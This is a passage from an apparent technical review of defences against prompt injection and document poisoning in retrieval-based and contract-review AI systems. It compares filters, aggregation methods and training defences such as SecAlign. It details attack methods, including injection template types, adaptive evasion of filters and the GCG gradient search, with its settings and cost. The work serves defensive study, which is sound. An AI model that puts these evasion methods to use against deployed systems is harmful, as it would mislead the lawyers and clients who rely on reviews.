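Pathmanathan and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Ordinary documents in their Natural Questions collection averaged 143. Documents altered by a gradient-based attack averaged 989 when the attack targeted the retriever Contriever and 5,726 when it targeted ANCE, so a perplexity filter would catch most of them. But documents altered to target a third retriever, Multilingual E5, averaged only 113. Readable attacks also scored below ordinary text. Documents with a copied question averaged 119, and documents that a language model had rewritten to match the question averaged 74.

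An adaptive attacker can easily get past this filter. Chang and colleagues' optimised passages had unusually high perplexity at first, but a simple change brought it below that of genuine documents without making the attack less effective. They also tested rephrasing the user's question before searching, which reduced retrieval of the planted passage by less than ten percentage points on most datasets. The attack recovered fully once they optimised it for several phrasings.

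Party names, citations, tables and scanning errors in legal documents can all raise perplexity, so a threshold low enough to catch subtle attacks might remove genuine exhibits. The filter may still be useful alongside clustering. CamoDocs passages averaged about 401 on the same GPT-2 measure, even after Jung and colleagues screened out the most awkward word changes. The example they published is plainly garbled.

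### Keeping only the relevant sentences

Another approach is to look for the text that answers the question and discard the rest, without trying to identify attacks. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, describe a filter of this kind for planted instructions. It splits the retrieved text into short spans, usually a sentence or two, and looks for a set of spans *C* that maximises:

MI(*q*, *C*) − α × Var(*C*)

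MI, or mutual information, measures how closely the spans, taken together, match the question *q*. The method estimates it as −½ log(1 − cos²), where cos is the cosine similarity between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the spans. A similarity of 0.5 gives about 0.14, and 0.9 gives about 0.83. Var measures how much the spans differ from one another, and α, set at 0.4, sets how heavily the method penalises those differences. An instruction to write an advertisement in the middle of an article about architecture would match the question poorly and differ from the other spans. Finding the exact best set would take too long, so the software gives each span a weight, adjusts all the weights by gradient ascent, and keeps the spans with the highest weights.

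Phan and colleagues tested five static attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. On short texts, MINE cut the average attack success rate from 70.5% to 0.6%. Keeping only the five spans most similar to the question cut the rate to 7.6%, so MINE's penalty for differences helps. On long texts of about 4,000 words, MINE cut the success rate from 75.5% to 0.4%.

Phan and colleagues also tested MINE against an adaptive attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and wrote planted text to match the document's topic. Attack success rose to 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy fell to 65%. They call MINE the only defence that remained usable under this attack. That is fair for long texts, where a trained detector blocked every attack but left the system answering only 23% of questions correctly. However, MINE still let through nearly one in four attacks on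 long texts, which makes it a weak safeguard for contract review.

The same experiments show that defences against false documents may not work on planted instructions. RAGDefender, a clustering filter designed for poisoned collections, reduced the success rate of the static attacks on short texts only to 52.3%. On long texts, the attacks succeeded slightly more often with the filter than without it.

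MINE barely reduced accuracy on clean short texts, but those questions suit it. Each long text in the benchmark contains one sentence that answers the question by itself. A contract often has no such sentence. The cap on liability may be in clause 12, the definition of "Losses" in clause 1, and an exception for data breaches in a schedule that never mentions the cap. MINE keeps 40 spans of a long text. If spans average 20 words, that is about a fifth of a 4,000-word contract, so the schedule could easily be discarded. The answer would then be wrong even though nobody had attacked the system. MINE also reorders the remaining spans by relevance, which can change what phrases like "subject to the foregoing" refer to.

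An attacker can also make an instruction relevant by placing it in the liability clause and wording it to be about liability. The misleading passage in the opponent's PDF is already relevant, so MINE would probably keep it.

### Answering from separate passages

The remaining approach limits how much bad passages can affect the answer once they reach the model. RobustRAG, introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), divides the retrieved passages into separate groups and has the model answer the question once from each group. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

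One version of RobustRAG combines the answers by counting keywords. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. Suppose the software has ten answers and ignores any keyword that appears in fewer than three. If six uncorrupted answers mention "negligence" and one corrupted answer mentions "strict liability", only "negligence" remains. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next token, so no single group of passages can control the choice.

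This design allows a mathematical guarantee. For a given question and number of bad passages, the software calculates the worst answer that any planted text could produce. If that answer is still correct, the question counts as certified. The guarantee holds even if attackers know everything about the system, and it covers planted instructions as well as false statements.

The main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no attack and could certify that 38% would stay correct under such an attack. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

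RobustRAG's protection weakens quickly as the number of malicious passages grows. Xiang and colleagues note that a reliable answer is possible only if honest passages that help answer the question outnumber malicious ones. When Jiao and colleagues planted three passages per question and retrieved ten, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 30% of the time with RobustRAG and 32% without any defence. Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question, enough to form a majority of the results, and the CamoDocs attack succeeded against RobustRAG 53% of the time on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B.

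RobustRAG also has to run the model once for each group, which is slow. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid this by combining embeddings instead of answers. Their method forms every possible subset of a fixed size from the retrieved passages and finds the one closest to the majority of the others. It works only if more than half of the subsets contain no bad passage:

C(*K* − ε, *n*) > ½ × C(*K*, *n*)

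Here *K* is the number of passages, ε is the number of bad ones, *n* is the subset size, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The default of eight passages in subsets of three gives 56 subsets. One bad passage leaves 35 clean subsets, which is a majority, but two leave only 20.

PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far planted passages can shift the combined embedding, but a small shift could still change the answer. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG for false documents, not planted instructions. It also gives the model an average of several passages' embeddings, which makes it harder for a lawyer to trace an answer to its source.

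### Why a majority is a poor test of law

The correct legal answer may appear in only one passage. If a supreme court overruled a line of cases last month, a search might return nine older judgments and the new one. A defence that stops any single passage from changing the answer would then return the old law. The same error can occur when one amendment replaces a term that appears in several earlier drafts.

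Answering from separate groups of passages also fails when no group is sufficient by itself. For example, the model cannot apply the liability cap in clause 12 correctly if the definition of "Losses" is in another group. Putting the whole contract in one group solves this, but then a planted clause can affect the entire answer.

In contract review, a defence may not be able to rely on most passages being trustworthy, because the counterparty wrote the whole draft and could be the attacker. Disclosure sets have a similar problem when one side supplies most of the documents.

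Aggregation is better suited to web searches and to folders of documents from many people. Xiang and colleagues group passages that rank next to each other in the search results, so an opponent who sends ten letters could influence several groups. A law firm could instead group passages by sender, which would give each opponent one vote no matter how many letters they sent.

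## Do prompt-injection filters work on contracts?

A counterparty usually writes every page of the draft it sends, so a contract reviewer has no text from other people to outweigh a planted clause. Many developers instead run the draft through a filter before the main model processes it. In the main test on contracts, most filters either flagged too many clean contracts or missed most of the planted instructions. General language models did the same job much better, but the test didn't include an attacker trying to get past them.

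### How a filter reaches a verdict

Most filters are small classifiers, similar in design to LEGAL-BERT, trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The filter splits a contract into pieces, usually of 512 tokens, and gives each piece a score from 0 to 1. The contract gets the score of its highest-scoring piece, so one piece above the threshold, normally 0.5, flags the whole contract.

Heimann and colleagues used two collections in which the median contract has 13 pieces. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 12% of clean 13-piece contracts (1 − 0.99¹³). The longest contract in their public collection has 152 pieces and would have a 78% chance of a false alarm. To flag only 1% of clean 13-piece contracts, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one piece in 1,300.

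### Eleven filters and 1,193 contracts

Heimann and colleagues ran eleven prompt-injection filters on 1,193 contracts, using the vendors' default thresholds. They knew of no earlier published false positive rate for these filters on legal contracts. Of the contracts, 683 were private ones from a commercial review service, mostly software subscriptions and service agreements. The other 510 came from CUAD, a public collection of contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

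To measure detection, they took 60 contracts from each collection and inserted one text at a time. The planted texts concerned a single review question, which was whether the contract contains service-level commitments, such as a guaranteed minimum uptime. Nine templates give the reviewer unauthorised orders:

- Two bluntly tell the model to abandon its earlier instructions.
- Two imitate messages or formatting from the reviewing software.
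- One poses as a leftover drafting note.
- Two are worded as ordinary clauses that dictate the answer or forbid one.
- One restricts which section the reviewer may cite.
- One declares the topic outside the scope of the review.

Two harmless insertions served as controls. One was a routine clause about sending notices, and the other was a request for any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its answers.

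The study's main measure of detection is paired AUC. AUC, short for area under the curve, is normally the chance that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The paired version compares each injected contract only with its own original, because some contracts score high even without an insertion. If an insertion raises the score of 40 contracts out of 60, lowers it for 10 and leaves 10 unchanged, the paired AUC is (40 + 5) / 60, or 0.75, with each tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5. A good filter should have a paired AUC close to 1 on attacks and close to 0.5 on harmless insertions.

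A filter with a good AUC can still be unusable. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes ranking texts by risk from deciding which to block, and notes that a filter can do well on general measures and still block too many legitimate texts. The last column of the table therefore shows the share of attacks each filter caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of clean contracts. Each cell gives the result for the private contracts first, then CUAD.

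| Filter | Clean contracts flagged | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless insertions | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 2-86M | 1.02% / 0.20% | 0.729 / 0.656 | 0.625 / 0.525 | 21.3% / 23.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% / 2.35% | 0.504 / 0.506 | 0.500 / 0.479 | 0.7% / 3.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% / 42.55% | 0.369 / 0.519 | 0.358 / 0.500 | 0.0% / 2.0% |
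| PIGuard | 8.64% / 11.96% | 0.700 / 0.795 | 0.533 / 0.546 | 4.6% / 31.3% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% / 11.76% | 0.898 / 0.888 | 0.833 / 0.729 | 38.0% / 31.5% |
| Five search patterns | 0.29% / 0.00% | n/a | n/a | 22.2% / 22.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.67% / 5.00% | 0.982 / 0.969 | 0.696 / 0.708 | n/a |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% in both | 1.000 in both | 0.642 / 0.692 | n/a |

The last two rows show general language models from Anthropic, prompted to act as filters. Their confidence ratings are too coarse to allow a threshold at exactly 1%.

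None of the specialised filters combined few false alarms with good detection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 414 of the 683 private contracts, about a hundred times as many as the version it replaced, but the older version caught almost no attacks. Two filters not shown in the table, one from deepset and one based on DistilBERT, flagged more than 90% of the private contracts and all of CUAD. PIGuard flagged 8.64% of the clean private contracts, or about one in twelve. For a contract split into 13 pieces, that rate corresponds to a false alarm on only about 0.7% of pieces.

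The five search patterns look for stock phrases, such as those telling a model to disregard its instructions. They caught the two blunt templates in every contract and none of the other seven. On the private contracts, they still beat Meta's Prompt Guard 2-86M on both false alarms and detection. A counterparty can easily avoid stock phrases, so this result is more a sign of weak filters than a reason to use the patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) found that a larger set of patterns caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without such keywords.

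### Wording matters more than function

Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences to find out what the filters react to. The sentences differed in what they asked for, whom they addressed, whether they used "must" or "shall", how they opened, and which contract topic they concerned. The researchers measured the effect of each feature by comparing sentences that differed only in that feature.

Opening a sentence with the stock phrase about ignoring instructions raised Prompt Guard 2-86M's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. ProtectAI v2's average rose from 0.54 to almost 1 when the sentence opened with "notwithstanding any other provision hereof". Lawyers often use that phrase, which may help explain why ProtectAI v2 flagged so many clean contracts.

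The specialised filters responded much less to what the sentence asked for. The researchers compared five harmful requests with a harmless one in similar wording. Wolf Defender, another of the eleven filters, flagged the harmful requests 28 percentage points more often than the harmless one, the largest gap among the specialised filters. PIGuard's gap was four points, and Horizon Labs' filter flagged the harmless request slightly more often. The gaps for Haiku and Opus were 94 and 98 points.

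Seven of the eleven filters gave lower scores to sentences that named an AI system than to sentences that said "you", even though a sentence addressed to an AI system ought to raise suspicion in a contract, where clauses normally bind people and companies. Some of the differences are too small to matter, but Wolf Defender's average score was 0.26 lower and ProtectAI v1's was 0.14 lower. A likely reason is that the injections in their training data mostly address a chatbot directly.

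Some filters had learned little more than particular phrases. ProtectAI v1 flagged 29 of the 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those contained a request to leave something out of the review. To test whether filters recognised that request or only its wording, the researchers had an OpenAI model write new attacks without seeing the originals. The new texts covered four other topics: liability caps, audit rights, indemnities and insurance. Google's Gemini then labelled each text without knowing the intended label and agreed with the OpenAI model on 91.7% of them. PIGuard and ProtectAI v1 detected a much smaller share of the newly worded attacks, while most other filters performed about the same as before.

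### Effects of the surrounding contract

A filter may detect an instruction on its own but miss it in a contract. ProtectAI v1 gave three of the four most blatant templates a high score when each was the only text. When the same three were inserted into contracts it had classified as clean, it flagged 2% of those contracts. PIGuard detected all four templates on their own and flagged 54% in context. The roughly 500 tokens of ordinary contract language around the instruction dilute the signal. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for the poor performance of general-purpose filters on résumés.

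Prompt Guard 2-86M and Wolf Defender detected none of the five templates that read more like contract text, even in isolation, and PIGuard detected only one, so dilution doesn't explain these misses. Cutting the contract into smaller pieces might help with diluted attacks, but it can't help with attacks that a filter misses even in isolation. It would also create more chances for false alarms.

Shorter pieces could cause other problems too. Heimann and colleagues took 300 passages from the middle of clean contracts and tested filters on progressively longer portions of each. The deepset and DistilBERT filters wrongly flagged nearly everything once a portion reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than many sentences. With an older version of Prompt Guard, the false-alarm rate instead fell by 37 percentage points as the text grew from 64 to 96 tokens.

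Horizon Labs' filter, which its developer trained specifically on injections in documents, has the best paired AUC of the eleven. But harmless insertions raised its score almost as reliably as attacks did, with paired AUCs on the private contracts of 0.833 for harmless insertions and 0.898 for attacks. Much of its apparent ability to detect attacks is therefore sensitivity to any insertion. This signal would be of little use to a firm, because it receives the counterparty's draft without a clean original to compare it with, and legitimate drafts also change between versions.

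Several filters' scores depended mostly on which contract the researchers had chosen. On the private collection, the choice of contract explained 97.6% of the variation in ProtectAI v2's scores, and the choice of insertion explained essentially none. Heimann and colleagues warn that parties with longer or more heavily formatted contracts could get worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

The results also changed with the topic of the attack. When the researchers adapted the same templates to a question about confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, PIGuard's rose from 0.700 to 0.884, and Horizon Labs' fell from 0.898 to 0.793. A firm could easily choose a different filter depending on which kind of clause it tested.

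### Claims that a matter is already settled

Three other templates contain no instruction. Two state that lawyers for both sides have already reviewed and settled the question. The third states that the relevant terms are in a separate letter and outside the review. A model that treats such a claim as true may skip a clause that is in the contract.

Apart from deepset and DistilBERT, which flag nearly everything, the specialised filters almost completely missed these three claims. Only the older Prompt Guard scored any of them above its threshold, and it did so for just one. When that claim was inside a contract, it flagged it in 2% of cases, the same rate as for harmless insertions.

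Claims that a side letter exists or that lawyers have already approved a clause are hard for any filter to judge because they can be true. A filter can't determine from the wording alone whether a side letter was ever written, and flagging every mention of one would raise many false alarms. Heimann and colleagues left plain false statements out of their study, but they suggest catching them by checking each answer against the contract text it cites. The same check would help against some claims of prior approval, because a service-level clause elsewhere in the contract would contradict them.

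Real attackers may well prefer making claims to giving instructions. Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés contained no instructions. Newer filters can also miss this kind of text. The filter in Rai's *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) caught 99.4% of planted instructions in the paper's own test data, but only 0.7% of 300 passages that stated fluent falsehoods without giving any instruction.

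### Language models as filters

A general language model can apply a written definition of an attack. Heimann and colleagues prompted models to report manipulation only if the text meets two conditions, one about whom it targets and one about the effect it would have. This lets a model distinguish an order to record a false answer from an ordinary obligation on the supplier. The researchers ran the prompt on Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, and on Claude Opus 4.8, which they treated as their frontier model. Both processed the same 512-token pieces as most of the specialised filters.

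With Opus, every planted instruction raised the contract's suspicion score above that of the clean original. Haiku came close, but about 80% of the time it also flagged a harmless request to include the effective date, which Opus didn't flag. Opus's paired AUC for harmless insertions was still above 0.5, because a small rise in the score changes the ranking even if the verdict remains "clean".

Both models also caught some of the claims that a matter was settled. Haiku caught more of them than Opus, which applied the definition more strictly.

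Running Opus on every piece of every contract is expensive, so the researchers also tested a cascade in which Haiku screens every piece and Opus checks only those that Haiku flags. On the private contracts, the cascade caught 90.0% of the planted instructions with no false positives, and it stopped flagging the harmless date request. It cost 6.5 times less than Opus alone and only 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, which adds about $2 per 10,000 contracts. The added cost is low because Haiku flags few clean contracts, which leaves little for Opus to check.

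The researchers compared the cascade with a simpler method that accepts Haiku's alarms only when its stated confidence is at least 95%. The simpler method caught 84.4% of the planted instructions, flagged 0.53% of clean contracts and still flagged the harmless date request 65% of the time. A check by a stronger model was evidently more useful than Haiku's stated confidence.

The cascade first runs Haiku, then uses Opus to check only the texts that Haiku flags, and it raises an alarm only if both models flag a text. This removes false alarms, but an attacker has to fool only one of the two models.

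Cost may be less of an obstacle in law than in other fields. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026), written by employees of the job site Indeed, describes frontier models as able to detect injections in résumés but far too slow and expensive for high-volume recruitment. A law firm reviews far fewer documents, and each is worth more. Speed could still matter to a lawyer waiting for an answer, but Heimann and colleagues didn't measure it.

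### How much weight the contract study can bear

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. The text gives the best specialised filter's paired AUC as 0.814, but that value isn't in the main results or the appendix. Horizon Labs' filter scored 0.888 and 0.898 in the main test, and PIGuard's 0.884 was the highest in the confidentiality test. Haiku's scores of 0.969 and 0.982 are higher than all of these, so the conclusion still holds. According to the text, the language models' detection rate is also four times that of the best filters. That is about right compared with Prompt Guard 2-86M, but Horizon Labs' filter caught 38.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so the cascade's 90.0% is only about 2.4 times as high.

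The language models' false positive rates probably rest on fewer contracts than the paper reports. It presents every rate as covering the full collections, which fits the specialised filters' results, but a 5.00% rate on CUAD's 510 contracts would mean 25.5 false alarms. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% match one and three contracts out of 60. If Opus was also tested on 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as about 5% even though it raised no false alarms. In the cost comparison, the 0.53% rate for confident Haiku alarms would fit one contract out of about 190. If the cascade's zero comes from the same sample, its true rate could be as high as 1.6%.

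The researchers work for a company that sells contract review, and they used their own templates and private contracts. They limited the risk of bias by repeating the main tests on the public CUAD collection, releasing their templates and prompts, and having other companies' models write and check extra attacks. Outsiders can check the CUAD results but not the private ones, which include the most detailed figures for the cascade.

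All the attacks were static, meaning that nobody revised them after seeing how the language models responded, and the researchers didn't run a gradient-based attack against those models. The 90.0% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the filter, and an adaptive attacker would probably evade it more often. An instruction spread over two distant clauses might also escape detection, because the filter never processes both clauses together. The study left out hidden text, which developers can remove before filtering, and covered only English-language commercial contracts from the US.

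The study also measured only detection. A contract reviewer might have ignored many of the instructions that the filters missed, so a 21% detection rate doesn't mean that 79% of attacks would succeed.

### Why success on other text doesn't carry over

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen filters on text that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries, bank records and product listings. Several of them were also in the contract study, and some did much better on the agent tasks than on contracts. Horizon Labs' filter caught 82.2% of attacks on one set of agent tasks and 100.0% on another, with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs. At the same false positive rate on contracts, it caught 38.0% and 31.5%. Prompt Guard 2-86M caught 69.4% and 57.9% on the agent tasks, compared with 21.3% and 23.9% on contracts.

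Liu's explanation is that a filter works on text whose form resembles its training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a public test that plants instructions in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on one set of agent tasks. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in a set of shop records, but only as short prompts. Training on those attacks didn't help PIGuard detect them in the shop records, where it caught 52.1% of them and 55.8% of the attacks that weren't in its training data.

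Munirathinam found an even larger drop for a filter that looks for sudden changes in writing style. The filter got a perfect score on a test set that came with the software, but caught none of the 30 planted instructions in a new set of 50 business documents. Adding search patterns and a method that compares text with known attacks raised the number caught to 22. The reported scores imply two false alarms among the 20 clean documents.

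Liu also tested language models as filters, with results that seem to contradict the contract study. Two open models with seven and eight billion parameters caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent tasks, fewer than the best specialised filters. But these models were much smaller than Opus, and Liu asked them about unwanted actions. One of them caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks meant to change the answer to the user's own question, which is what an attack on contract review does. Liu didn't test other prompts, so the poor results could be due to either the model or the wording. Heimann and colleagues wrote their prompt for contract review, so a firm may not get the same results from a generic one.

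Legal language causes false alarms in court documents too. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained filters on general text and tested two of them on harmless passages from specialised fields. Each flagged about 25% of 250 passages from the European Court of Human Rights, compared with about 1% of financial passages and almost no medical ones. For one filter, the rate on legal passages varied widely between training runs, so 25% is a rough figure.

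One way to reduce false positives is to train filters on harmless text that resembles an attack. Shire and Kim added 419 such examples, all written for the purpose. Their best filter's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar invented texts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on security-related prompts from public collections of real conversations and instructions. They didn't test training on examples from those collections. The results suggest that developers of legal AI should train filters on real contracts rather than imitations, but no test has shown how much that would help.

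### Filters that use more information

Rai's filter for retrieval pipelines processes the user's question together with the retrieved passage. An instruction to delete earlier output may be normal in a software manual but suspicious in a news article, so the context can show whether it is malicious when the sentence alone can't. Rai tested the filter on 120 pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one setting and malicious in the other. It classified both cases correctly in 75% of pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI v2, which processed only the passage.

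The question made less difference on ordinary examples, where the filter caught 99.4% of attacks with it and 98.7% without it. It is unlikely to help much in contract review, because an attacker would write the planted clause about the same subject. At Rai's false positive rate of 2.6% per passage, the filter would also wrongly flag about 29% of clean contracts split into 13 passages, if errors were independent. The test data came from the same language model as the training data, and Rai says the filter still needs testing on legal documents and against adaptive attackers, among other things.

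Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, avoid training a separate classifier and use the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They collect activations for instructions and for ordinary information, then find a direction *w* that separates the two:

*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the average activation for instructions, μ₀ is the average for information, and Σ is the covariance matrix for instructions. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which instructions vary, such as choice of verb. A text gets a high score if its activation lies far along *w*. The method uses scores on harmless text to set a threshold at each of several layers of the model, and flags a text only if its score exceeds the threshold at enough of those layers.

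Voting is meant to cancel out random errors. If each of *L* layers wrongly flags a share β of harmless texts, and a flag requires a share *q* of the votes, the combined false positive rate is at most exp(−2*L*(*q* − β)²). With a majority rule and a 10% false positive rate per layer, this limit is about 4% for ten layers and less than 0.2% for twenty. The formula assumes that the layers make independent errors, but they all process the same text, so a clause that resembles an instruction at one layer will probably resemble one at others.

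Chen and colleagues report false positive rates below 1% on short, general tasks such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. They didn't test contracts, where sentences about what people shall do could resemble instructions. A firm could set the method's thresholds using its own clean contracts, which is an advantage over a filter with a fixed threshold. But the method needs access to the main model's activations, so a firm can't add it to a closed model it reaches over the internet.

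### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few documents contain an attack. Shire and Kim calculated that if one input in 1,000 was an injection, only 7% of their best filter's alarms would be real. The same filter had looked nearly perfect on a test set where about half the inputs were attacks.

No one knows how many contracts contain planted instructions, but at the same rate of one in 1,000, five of 5,000 contracts would contain an attack. Based on its results on the private contracts, Prompt Guard 2-86M would catch one of the five and flag about 50 clean contracts. The cascade would catch four or five. It would raise no false alarms if its actual false positive rate is zero, but about 80 if the rate is 1.6%. A firm would need to run the cascade on several thousand of its own clean contracts to learn which figure is closer.

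Zhang and colleagues built a cheaper cascade for résumés, which the recruitment company hireEZ now uses. Simple rules first look for text that is tiny or close to the background colour, and a language model then classifies each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or a harmless formatting error. A law firm could use the same rules on incoming drafts at almost no cost, but a language model would still have to check the whole contract for instructions in visible clauses.

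## Can a language model be trained to ignore planted instructions?

As well as using a filter, developers can train the main model to treat a document as material to analyse, whatever instructions it contains. This training stops most handwritten instructions from working, and the best version leaves the model about as useful as before. However, the training fails against an attacker who has the model's weights and searches for text that defeats it. Stronger searches have succeeded more than 80% of the time against the best-known open defences, which seemed to block earlier searches almost completely.

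### Keeping instructions and documents apart

Databases once had a similar weakness. A website would paste a visitor's search term into a database command, so a visitor who typed a command instead could get the database to run it. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the search term separately. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to language models.

StruQ puts the user's instruction in one section of the model's input and the document in another. It marks the sections with reserved tokens called delimiters and deletes any copies of them from the document. A counterparty therefore can't type a delimiter into a contract to make the model treat the next sentence as the user's instruction.

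A model has to learn what the delimiters mean, so the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). Some examples were ordinary, and others had an extra instruction in the document section and a correct answer that ignored it. Afterwards, every handwritten attack they tried on Llama and Mistral models succeeded less than 2% of the time.

Chen and colleagues did not claim similar protection against gradient-based attacks. GCG, the standard gradient-guided search for text that forces a language model to produce a chosen output, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

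### Showing the model the wrong answer

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the attacker's answer less likely. In a classifier with two labels, making one label more likely makes the other less likely. But a language model can produce a vast number of texts, so the right answer can become more likely while the attacker's answer becomes only slightly less likely.

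SecAlign's training examples therefore contain both answers. Each one has a document with a planted instruction, a good answer to the user's request, and a bad answer that obeys the planted instruction. Software builds these examples by copying an instruction from one task into the data of another, so nobody has to label them. The training method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

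*L* = −log σ(β × (*r*₊ − *r*₋))

Here *r*₊ is the change in the log probability of the good answer since training began, and *r*₋ is the same for the bad answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If the bad answer's log probability falls by 20 and the good answer's stays the same, the loss drops to 0.13.

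The researchers tested SecAlign on 208 short tasks. Each planted instruction told the model to print one fixed word, and an attack succeeded only if the answer began with that word. Handwritten attacks succeeded 0% of the time on all five models defended with SecAlign. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GCG succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign.

Those two figures, which suggest the defences are nearly immune to gradient-based attacks, were among the most favourable in the paper. On the same model, an attack that trains a second language model to write the harmful text succeeded 45% of the time against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign. On three models that their developers had not trained to follow instructions, GCG succeeded 41% to 60% of the time against StruQ and 1% to 14% against SecAlign.

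### Meta-SecAlign

SecAlign turned out to damage larger models. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2% on AgentDojo, a test in which models use software tools. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the document, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's.

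Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also replaces training answers written by an old OpenAI model with answers from the model about to be trained, so that training doesn't change that model's writing style unnecessarily. The new 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, more than the undefended model, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

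Much contract language gives orders, and one result suggests that a model trained this way would not ignore it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite imperative sentences without obeying them, the defended 70B model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended one. They did not try this on contracts.

The defence also depends on the software separating untrusted text from instructions. A contract tool that loads a file can put it in the document section. But if a lawyer pastes a clause into the chat box, the counterparty's words may end up in the section that the model is trained to follow.

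On the fixed-word test, handwritten attacks succeeded against the 70B model 0.5% of the time, while GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time. Against an 8B version, GCG succeeded 20.7% of the time. The researchers reported these figures themselves and wrote that prompt injection "is not solved".

### How GCG searches

The attacker writes a planted instruction and adds a string of meaningless tokens, usually 20, after it. GCG changes those tokens to make the model more likely to produce a target output. Its loss is the negative log probability of that output:

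*L*(*x*) = −Σ log P(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)

Here *x* is the whole input, including the added tokens, and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. Suppose the target has two tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 10%, and the second a probability of 50% once the first is in place, the loss is 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, describe the usual settings. Each step of the search works as follows:

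1. The gradient estimates the effect of every possible token swap, and the program lists the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. The program picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model to find the true loss for each.
3. It keeps the version with the lowest loss and uses it to begin the next step.

A standard attack runs for 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations. This covers a tiny fraction of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One team measured about three seconds per step on short texts with one data-centre processor. At that speed, the attack takes only 25 minutes.

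The gradient may contribute less to GCG's search than the method's name suggests. Pandya and colleagues ran GCG on 50 examples and compared it with a version that chose its candidate swaps at random. The two reached almost the same loss, averaged over several runs. The random starting text affected the results much more. An attacker who can't compute gradients but can measure the loss, for instance through an online service that reveals the probability of each output token, might therefore do nearly as well. But sending 256,000 queries would be slow, and the provider might notice.

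### Why the first results were too low

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) reran standard GCG on 50 of the fixed-word tasks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the attack succeeded against StruQ 42% of the time instead of the reported 4%, and against SecAlign 6% of the time instead of 0%. On a Mistral model, the rates rose from 15% to 88% against StruQ and from 1% to 18% against SecAlign.

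They traced the gap to a mismatch in the original code, which optimised each attack with one prompt template and tested it with another. A prompt template is the fixed wording and markers that software puts around the instruction and the document. GCG tunes its suffix to the exact input, so a suffix built for one template may fail on a different one.

The replication also has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues report the StruQ result on Llama as 42% when comparing it with the original paper but as 26% in their main results, though both figures are far above 4%. The 6% for SecAlign is three successes in 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%.

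The mistake also suggests a practical obstacle for attackers. A counterparty who has the right model's weights but guesses the wrong template is in much the same position as the original testers. The low rates may therefore give some indication of how an attacker who knows only part of the system would fare, although nobody designed the test to measure that.

### Starting the search in a better place

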